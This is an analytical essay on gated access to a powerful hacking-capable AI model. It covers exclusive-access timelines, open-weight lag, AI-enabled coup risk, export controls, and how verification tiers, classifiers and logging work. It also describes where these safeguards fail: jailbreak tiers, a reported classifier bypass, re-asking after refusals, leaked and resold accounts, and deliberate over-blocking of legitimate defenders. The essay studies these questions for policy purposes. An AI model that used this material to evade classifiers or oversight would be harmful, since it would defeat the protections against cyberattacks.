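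The review also explains why some early comparisons showed the two models almost tied. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos than the one partners received, and several benchmarks were too nearly solved to distinguish the best models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the partners' version on a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

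The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this increase Mythos caused, because the partners also had a great deal of free usage. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on it. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

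Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. If cheaper models can find most of the flaws, then organisations without Mythos lost less defensive ability than the public alarm suggested, and the main ability exclusive to Anthropic and its partners was attack. But exploit writing also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Partners therefore had fewer false alarms to check, which saves a lot of time when a model reports thousands of possible bugs.

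### How long the exclusive period lasted

The exclusive period is the time during which only the developer, the government and chosen partners have a given capability. It ends when the developer makes the capability generally available or when others match it, so its length is the shorter of two times:

exclusive period = min(*W*, *M*)

Here *W* is how long the developer withholds the capability and *M* is how long others need to match it. If a developer withheld a model for two years and someone published equally capable weights after six months, the exclusive period would be six months.

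For most of what Mythos could do, *W* was the 63 days until Fable 5 went on sale. The exclusive period may have been shorter, because OpenAI's models were close behind in general ability. Mowshowitz cites an analysis in which Ramez Naam put Mythos only narrowly ahead of them, though another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, disputes that the analysis is meaningful.

Hacking is different because Fable's safeguards block most of it, so general customers still didn't have that ability after June 9. The exclusive period therefore depends on *M*, which depends on who counts as "others". OpenAI needed less than three months. In August, Epoch AI described both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's next model, as very large leaps in hacking ability. But OpenAI also restricted this ability to vetted users, so two gated services now offered it and the public still had no access.

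| Capability | Who had it | What ended the period | Length from April 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos's general abilities | Anthropic, the government and partners | Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 | At most 63 days |
| Mythos-level exploit writing from one developer | Anthropic, the government and partners | OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26 | 80 days |
| Mythos-level exploit writing behind any gate | Two developers, the government and vetted users | Nothing by October 16 | At least 192 days |

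Anthropic's staff had another 42 days before April 7, when they alone could use the model.

#### How far behind are open-weight models?

The last row of the table depends on open-weight models, since anyone can run them without permission. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. On 70 separate hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

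The US government's testing body, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI added in its full assessment that the model was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, as the best open-weight model on its hacking index, on par with the closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

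| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking in general | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Mostly exploit writing | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best from January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train towards a public test, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

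A Mythos-level hacking model will probably not be available to everyone until after November 2026. That date comes from adding the usual lag of six or seven months to Mythos's announcement on April 7, but the lag measures how far open-weight models trail a steady trend, and Mythos was a jump above it. GLM-5.3 came out in August at the level that closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary closed model would have reached its level in about November 2026. An open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the trend would then reach it in May or June 2027, 13 to 14 months after the announcement. Using Epoch's interval of 3 to 13 months for the lag gives a range of 9 to 20 months.

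This rough projection would be too long if developers can copy a jump faster than they could have made it, which is plausible with distillation, or if GPT-5.6 reflects a steeper trend. AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Some dangerous abilities have already spread, whatever the index shows. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with suitable hardware has been able to run that model since August 25, 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the exclusive period for this kind of attack had probably ended by then.

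A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* put Chinese models seven months behind American ones and cited a British government estimate that AI hacking capabilities are doubling every four months, down from every eight. By that measure, a seven-month lead makes a model 1.8 times as capable at the slower rate and 3.4 times as capable at the faster one. Restriction could therefore give its beneficiaries a bigger advantage each year even if rivals stay the same number of months behind.

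### The case that withholding concentrates power

From the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 until April 2026, anyone with a few dollars could use roughly the best AI available. Developers often had better models internally, but they were usually preparing to sell them. The concentration argument is that Mythos ended this arrangement for good. More capable models will also be more dangerous, so the reason for withholding Mythos will apply to each of its successors. The gap between what companies can train and what the public can use will keep growing. People with access can use the models to get further ahead, and everyone else has no obvious way to make them share.

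Limiting a model to defensive work doesn't remove this worry. In peacetime everyone gains when a bank fixes its software, but in a conflict, the side with repaired systems can attack without fearing retaliation in kind. Whoever chooses the model's first users therefore chooses who will be hard to attack. A developer could also exploit exclusive access commercially. If a model could run most of a startup by itself, its developer could found companies in every industry, or demand a large share of other people's companies in return for access.

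The most alarming possibility is that a small group could use restricted AI to stage a coup. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could replace many of those people, and they treat exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main risk factors. In one of their scenarios, a group with a large advantage in hacking disables some autonomous military systems and takes over others, which it uses to stop forces loyal to the government from intervening. Coups have often succeeded with few troops because everyone else hesitated.

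Mythos makes part of this scenario easier to imagine, since it reduces the number of skilled hackers a small group would need. But a coup would require much more. Militaries would first have to depend heavily on autonomous weapons, and the plotters would have to break into many of them at once. AISI's tests don't show that Mythos could do this, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The plotters would also need people to obey them afterwards.

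The Stimson Center argues that gated releases and export controls give a few companies and agencies the power to decide who gets AI and what answers people receive. It gives an example from Fable's launch. Users normally saw a notice when the safeguards passed a request to the weaker model, but not when the request looked like distillation. AI researchers objected that this hampered open research, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. Until then, affected users had been getting worse answers without knowing it, and they depended on the developer to tell them.

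Stimson also argues that restriction distracts from the lasting solution of making computer systems harder to attack. While officials were limiting access to models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the cybersecurity agency CISA. This is a strong criticism of the government's priorities, but it doesn't show that restricting Mythos caused the proposed cut. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction the normal way of dealing with dangerous models.

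The concentration argument is weakest in its claim that the shift is irreversible. OpenAI once restricted GPT-2 and GPT-3, and far better models are now free to download. Anthropic soon put most of Mythos's abilities on sale. But the hacking abilities have stayed gated for much longer, so the argument is stronger for particular dangerous skills than for AI as a whole.

### The case for keeping the number of holders small

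The best reply to the concentration argument is that open release gives the same dangerous capability to people who are harder to stop. If four or five companies can train the most dangerous models, a government can inspect all of them, and countries could even limit what they do by treaty. Once the weights are public, anyone can have a copy, and inspectors cannot check everyone who does.

The safeguards that remain after an open-weight release did little to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a hacking task, so the testers asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. The models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

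Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were worried about GLM-5.2 for this reason. By August, researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The incident confirms that attackers use such tools, but we can't tell from it how much damage they could have done without them.

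Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks openness helps defenders more than attackers, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. His company used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models' guardrails blocked its requests. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

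They may both be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while a hospital mostly waits for its suppliers to send updates. The hospital could benefit a lot if its suppliers had a better model than the criminals for a few months. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as this kind of preparation time.

The same preparation can reduce concentration. When a partner uses Mythos to find a flaw and sends out a patch, neither Anthropic nor the NSA can exploit that flaw on updated machines any more. An agency that instead keeps the flaw secret preserves its own advantage and leaves everyone else exposed. A long exclusive period used for repairs could therefore concentrate power less than a short one used to collect exploits.

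This reply depends on someone watching the few holders. Having few users makes supervision possible but doesn't guarantee that it happens. Anthropic can watch its partners, but developers' internal use gets little outside oversight, and an intelligence agency's work is secret.

### Companies and the state

Power over a withheld model can concentrate in the company that built it or in the government, and the dangers differ. The company has the weights, can train the next version and can close any account, but it cannot arrest anyone. The government can force the company to act, and its soldiers, police and spies could use the model against people, but it depends on the company for the model unless it seizes the weights or builds its own.

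Adding partners lets more people use a model without giving them control over it. When Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in June, many more people could use Mythos for defence, but all of them still depended on Anthropic's permission. After June 12 they also depended on the US government's permission, which moved control towards the state.

The Next Web suggests the government wanted to monopolise Mythos through the NSA. The reported worry in April about computing power fits that reading, but the much larger expansion in June counts against it. That expansion followed talks with the government and included partners abroad.

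The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon kept them in check to some extent. Because Anthropic kept its two limits, the Pentagon could not use Claude under the contract for the purposes they prohibited. The dispute also brought both sides' reasons into court, where judges could examine them. If Anthropic had agreed to drop the limits, the public might have learned much less.

But one supplier's refusal stops the government only if it has no other supplier, and the Pentagon immediately turned to OpenAI. Whatever terms OpenAI obtained, the government still had access to frontier AI, and the company that refused lost business. In that respect, the standoff moved power from one supplier to another. Several developers with the same limits, or a law binding whichever company won the contract, could check the state much better than one developer could.

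The government's power over companies has similar limits. The export control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which no customer could have made it do. The order was a check on a company that had been deciding for itself what was safe to sell. But officials then decided which American institutions could regain access to Mythos 5, and nobody outside the negotiations had a say. Those without access, including foreign defenders and small software projects, gained nothing from the dispute between Anthropic and the government until it ended.

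Conflict between a developer and a government agency is in some ways less worrying than close cooperation, because if both want to keep a capability secret, neither has a reason to expose the other. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent institutions. For a hacking model, these could include the security staff of the legislature and the courts, as well as agencies that report to the president.

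### Can export controls keep a capability contained?

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (July 1, 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot preserve its lead by denying frontier AI to others. Their main evidence is that Washington tightened chip restrictions for three years, and Chinese developers still narrowed the gap by building cheaper models and publishing the weights. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

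Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June order made this worse by showing foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model free of export control risk. The order also shut out many of the people who build American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading US labs were born abroad.

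Some parts of this case are weaker than others. Training a frontier model takes longer than a day, so the order could have influenced how Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 but not whether the model existed. The OpenRouter figures mostly reflect price and convenience, and are little evidence of who can build a model as good at hacking as Mythos. A narrowing gap also doesn't prove that chip controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

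The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides some evidence that denial can slow a developer down. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. By the calculation above, such a delay could extend the exclusive period well beyond 14 months.

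But that evidence is about chips and distillation, and Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about the order on Fable and Mythos. Barring an engineer in Toronto from a hosted model doesn't stop a Chinese company from training its own, though it may make distillation harder. Export controls can probably delay rivals if they restrict what those rivals need to build a model, but they are much less useful once several rivals know how to build one.

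### Chinese developers are starting to hold back

Much of the argument about spread assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best weights. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The weights arrived sooner than planned, on August 25, eleven days after the announcement, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

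Eleven days is too short for most organisations to install patches. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's guardrails were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models.

Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training, while keeping general coding skills, because it did not want to publish weights that would push the limits of AI hacking. This could work better than safeguards added afterwards, since a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned. But if hacking ability comes with general coding skill, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos, some of it may return as Kimi improves. Users can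 also retrain the model on the missing material.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers in the policy DeepSeek published in December. DeepSeek may publish a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model. If the new model equals or beats the existing one, the company must do more analysis, reduce the risks and approve the release. If it reaches the global frontier in a dangerous area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek needs documented evidence that it is safely below the company's red lines before publishing the weights. Testers must try open-weight candidates without the protections of a hosted service, as a real attacker would.

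This is a sensible test, but its lower tiers depend on what others have already published. If one company releases a more dangerous model, even carelessly, every other company with a similar policy can then release models up to that level with less scrutiny. The policy will therefore restrain DeepSeek most when it is ahead of other open-weight developers.

The Chinese government, rather than the developers, may decide whether the best Chinese models remain available overseas. In July it discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Webster argued in August that the government had not yet chosen between openness and control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In a July speech, President Xi Jinping praised open source but also called for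 AI to remain secure and controllable.

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad but exempts access through an API. China would therefore let foreigners send requests to a model that stays in China but limit their ability to run it themselves. This is almost the reverse of the US order in June, which stopped foreigners from using a hosted service. The proposal's effect will depend largely on whether officials treat publishing weights as an export.

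If these restrictions hold, fewer criminals will get the best Chinese models and the exclusive period will last longer. It will also be harder to know who has which capabilities, because researchers measure the lag by testing released models, and a company that keeps its best model private will seem further behind than it is. The Chinese state could still use that model. It already requires security assessments before public services launch, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it holds stakes in leading AI companies. A Chinese developer would therefore probably find it harder to refuse its government than Anthropic did. Restriction in both countries might keep Mythos-level hacking from ordinary criminals for another year or more, but leave it available to two rival states and the companies closest to them.

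## How a gated service works and where it fails

Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but also from almost everyone else. A gated service is meant to be more selective. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models' strongest hacking abilities this way. Since defenders and attackers often send the same requests, the developer needs other evidence of who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

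### From application to review

Suppose an engineer at a water company reads about a flaw in software the company uses and wants a Claude model to confirm that attackers could exploit it there. Anthropic's safeguards may well block that request from an ordinary customer. To get an answer, the company can join the program described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

An administrator applies with a government photo ID and the company's legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. The company must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replaces its programs' login keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login methods. Account security matters because a thief who steals a verified account also gets its privileges,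 but an attestation doesn't prove that the company does what it says.

Anthropic then assigns the company to a tier. The higher tiers are for red teams, people who test an organisation's systems by attacking them with its permission.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
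| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The engineer needs only Defense Access. For Red Team Access, the company would have to run background checks and provide evidence such as security certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

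When the engineer sends the request, a safeguard classifier checks it using the settings for the engineer's tier. If the request passes, the model answers. Without verification, the engineer would be using Fable, and a blocked request would go to a weaker Opus model.

Anthropic stores each request and its answer for 30 days because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 succeeded. A classifier that judges each message separately has to catch every attempt, but a hundred near-identical attempts are easy to spot in a log.

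Automated systems search the stored data for such patterns. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read this data, but a small group of reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Many business customers objected to the policy. In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, the technology analysis firm Constellation Research called it "a big unforced error", especially since OpenAI and other rivals still offered to store no data. Anthropic responded by developing a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring still searches the logs but sends its warnings to the customer's own security staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier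 Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system is ready, some customers can use Fable with no data retention.

This should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch both. It would work much less well if the customer were the attacker, because the warning would go to the attacker. Most of the companies that helped design the system are large banks and other well-known firms, which are unlikely to be attackers themselves.

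The last control is that Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. On Anthropic's developer platform, if an organisation exceeds its tier's user limit, all its teams automatically lose their special access until the number of users is back within the limit.

### Anthropic's pair and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the current versions, on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They still share one underlying model, and Mythos is now open to verified biomedical researchers as well as security professionals. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a verified user pays nothing extra for Mythos. Mythos Preview cost about three times as much in April.

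OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as of May, and shows how each handled a request for a working exploit of a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered a harmless alternative such as a tool that checks for outdated software. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test program to run it on, but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, also prepared the live attack and carried it out on a test service.

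| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public | Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| Verified defenders | Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access |
| Authorised attackers | Mythos 5.2, Red Team or Specialized Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview |
| After a block | A weaker model usually answers Fable users | The model refuses or offers something safer |
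| What changes between levels | Safeguards on the same model | Safeguards, plus a version trained to refuse less |

The last row matters less than it seems to. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. Verified users of either company therefore mostly get permission to use abilities the public model already has.

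Anthropic began with organisations it had picked itself, while OpenAI built its programme around identity checks, but the two programmes have since become more alike. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic launched its verification programme. Anthropic's programme at first covered only its Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. On October 6, Anthropic added the three tiers and extended the programme to Mythos. Independent researchers can now apply for Mythos, which about 50 organisations had in April. Neither company's description of its programme gives the number of verified users.

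Sending blocked requests to a weaker model is kinder to users than refusing them, but that model has to stay much weaker than the gated one, which is hard when every model improves. On a hacking test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, ahead of the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserved for vetted users. Opus 5.5 therefore needs safeguards of its own, and Anthropic now includes it in the verification programme. Every developer that gates its best model will have to keep extending the gate to cheaper models as they improve.

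A third arrangement gives customers the results of the model's work without letting them prompt it. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos to scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person has to approve each fix. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can steer the model directly, and a customer who can only receive patches cannot ask for an exploit.

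That is a good argument, and this arrangement could reach the hospitals and small utilities that will never have a red team. It doesn't remove the risk completely, because an attacker can also use a list of flaws to see where to look. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership. The product also can't replace direct access for specialists, who often try things that no product designer planned for.

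Authorisation is harder to verify than identity, and both companies largely have to trust the member about it. Whether an attack is a legitimate test depends on who owns the target and whether they agreed, which a passport doesn't show. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

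### The safety margin and what it costs

Anthropic sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. It classes requests to build a chain of exploits as harmful, and requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous because defenders look for them every day. When Fable 5 launched in June, its classifiers blocked harmful and ambiguous requests, and deliberately blocked some that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

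The margin helps because attackers disguise their requests. A good disguise can push a dangerous request slightly past the classifier's line between safe and dangerous. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so getting slightly past that line isn't enough.

Because very few users are attackers, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, if a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 99 harmful requests and flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

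| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 99 | 99,999 |
| Answered | 1 | 9,899,901 |

The classifier stops 99 of 100 harmful requests, but only about one in a thousand of the 100,098 requests it blocks is harmful. If a wider margin raised the share of harmful requests it catches to 99.9% and the share of harmless ones it flags to 2%, it would on average block roughly one more harmful request and another 100,000 harmless ones.

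Whether that is worth it depends on what the extra harmful request could do and how much a block hurts the user. If the request could help shut down a hospital, then 100,000 people getting a slightly worse answer from Opus may be acceptable. Refusing them outright would hurt them more, so the case for such a wide margin depends on the fallback model.

By the same arithmetic, verified users should get looser settings. If only one in 10 million requests from verified defenders were harmful, the classifier in the example would block about 100,000 legitimate ones to stop it. But with looser settings, anyone who gets verified under false pretences also faces weaker safeguards.

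#### How often Fable's safeguards intervened

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards diverted a request in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% in the example. Anthropic's figure covered biology, chemistry and suspected distillation as well as hacking.

*Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance*, from Constellation Research, objected that an average doesn't show who gets blocked. If 4% of customers did security work and were blocked in every session, and nobody else was ever blocked, the average would be only 4% even though the model was nearly useless to the security customers. Anthropic hasn't published the rate for security professionals, which would be a much better measure of how much the margin hinders defenders.

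In June, after the Amazon report, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

In September Anthropic loosened Fable's hacking safeguards. Users of its coding tool could expect these safeguards to interrupt them about 60% less per session with Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that reduction came from allowing the public to use Fable to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic still diverted requests to write exploits, run break-in tests or search compiled programs for flaws. The restriction on compiled programs is sensible because a company checking its own product usually has the readable source code, whereas an outsider may have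 only the compiled program. But it inconveniences malware analysts, who rarely have the source code.

In the June dispute, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic let every customer do that with a stronger model. Either the original margin was wider than it needed to be, or Anthropic judged that the danger had fallen as defenders prepared and other models caught up.

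Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance for ordinary users. On a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 scored less than one percentage point apart on a test of scientific research. For most work outside security and biology, then, the public version is nearly as good as the restricted one.

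### Bypasses

A gate can fail when someone bypasses its safeguards with a jailbreak. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

Tests before launch support some confidence in Fable's safeguards. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another tester sent Fable harmful requests in single messages, some of which drew on 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing.

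The British result is the most worrying of these because it came so quickly. Single messages are also an easier test than a long conversation, in which a determined attacker can keep adjusting an approach. 1,000 hours is not much compared with the time thousands of people can spend on a model after launch. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made immune, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for it to notice them before anyone uses them widely.

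Once a jailbreak appears, a developer has to decide how urgently to react, and in June the government and Anthropic had no shared way of judging that. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
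- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily others can find or learn the technique.

The Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain, because much weaker models could produce the same results. The criterion is reasonable, but it means that the same jailbreak of the same hosted model will score lower as open-weight models get better at hacking, even though the absolute danger hasn't fallen.

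### Leaks and resold accounts

Someone who gets hold of a privileged account doesn't need a jailbreak. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton writes that access is restricted to select companies "except for when it's not", alluding to lapses like the forum leak in April.

The risk grows with the number of members. If each of *n* members has a probability *p* of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

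1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance is 39% for 50 members, 70% for 120 (the size the White House objected to in April), and 87% for 200 (roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion). A developer that chooses its members carefully and is 99% sure of each one can therefore still expect a leak before long.

The 1% figure is hypothetical, and the April incident suggests that it may be too low. With fifty such members, the chance of a leak in the first month would be about 4%, yet outsiders were using the model on the day it was announced. If they got in through a member, either Anthropic was unlucky or early members were more likely to leak than the example assumes, and one incident isn't enough to tell which.

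The members' risks of a leak are also unlikely to be independent. Many members may use the same contractor or login software, and a single weakness there could expose all of them. This makes a year without any leak somewhat more likely than the formula predicts, but it makes a bad year much worse.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of users in each organisation. If every user has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking access, an organisation with 75 users has a 7% chance of a leak that year. This is a good reason for Anthropic to cap the number of users in its higher tiers, and a reason to worry about the lowest tier, which has no default limit and now includes Mythos.

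The developer can close a leaked account, so the damage depends on how quickly someone notices the leak. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, so an intruder could do a lot of damage in a day.

Some customers sell access to their accounts. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. A buyer of an ordinary account faces the same classifiers as any other customer. A verified account would be worth far more, since its owner has already passed the checks. Login rules strong enough to stop thieves can't stop an owner who cooperates with the buyer. Logs are more useful, because the activity of a new user in another country,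 working on different targets, will probably look different from the owner's.

### Distillation

Anthropic says that distillation often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. Each account may look like a normal customer, so a classifier that checks one message at a time can't solve this problem either.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a publicly documented technique for extracting the model's private reasoning, going further than diverting suspected attempts to a weaker model. To avoid breaking existing customers' software, it at first applied the change only to new developer accounts, and will apply it to everyone with later models.

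Gating protects hacking skills from being copied better than it protects general skills. If the public version of Fable won't write exploits, a rival can't use its answers to train another model to write them. But the public version answers most other coding questions, and a rival that copies its general coding skill may also get some of its hacking ability.

### Defenders who get refused

Security professionals are the people most likely to trigger a hacking safeguard. Axios quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn saying at Fable's launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model.

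Verification is supposed to fix this, and sometimes does so quickly. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whose request Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon. Neither the model nor the legitimacy of the work had changed in between, but Anthropic now knew who was asking.

Helton compares the system to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must identify each customer, learn what normal activity looks like, and watch risky accounts more closely. The comparison is apt, and it extends to the drawbacks, since such rules suit established businesses with tidy paperwork. For example, independent researchers can't get Red Team Access at all, however skilled, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get it only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with security certifications,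 and can show recent work for a client.

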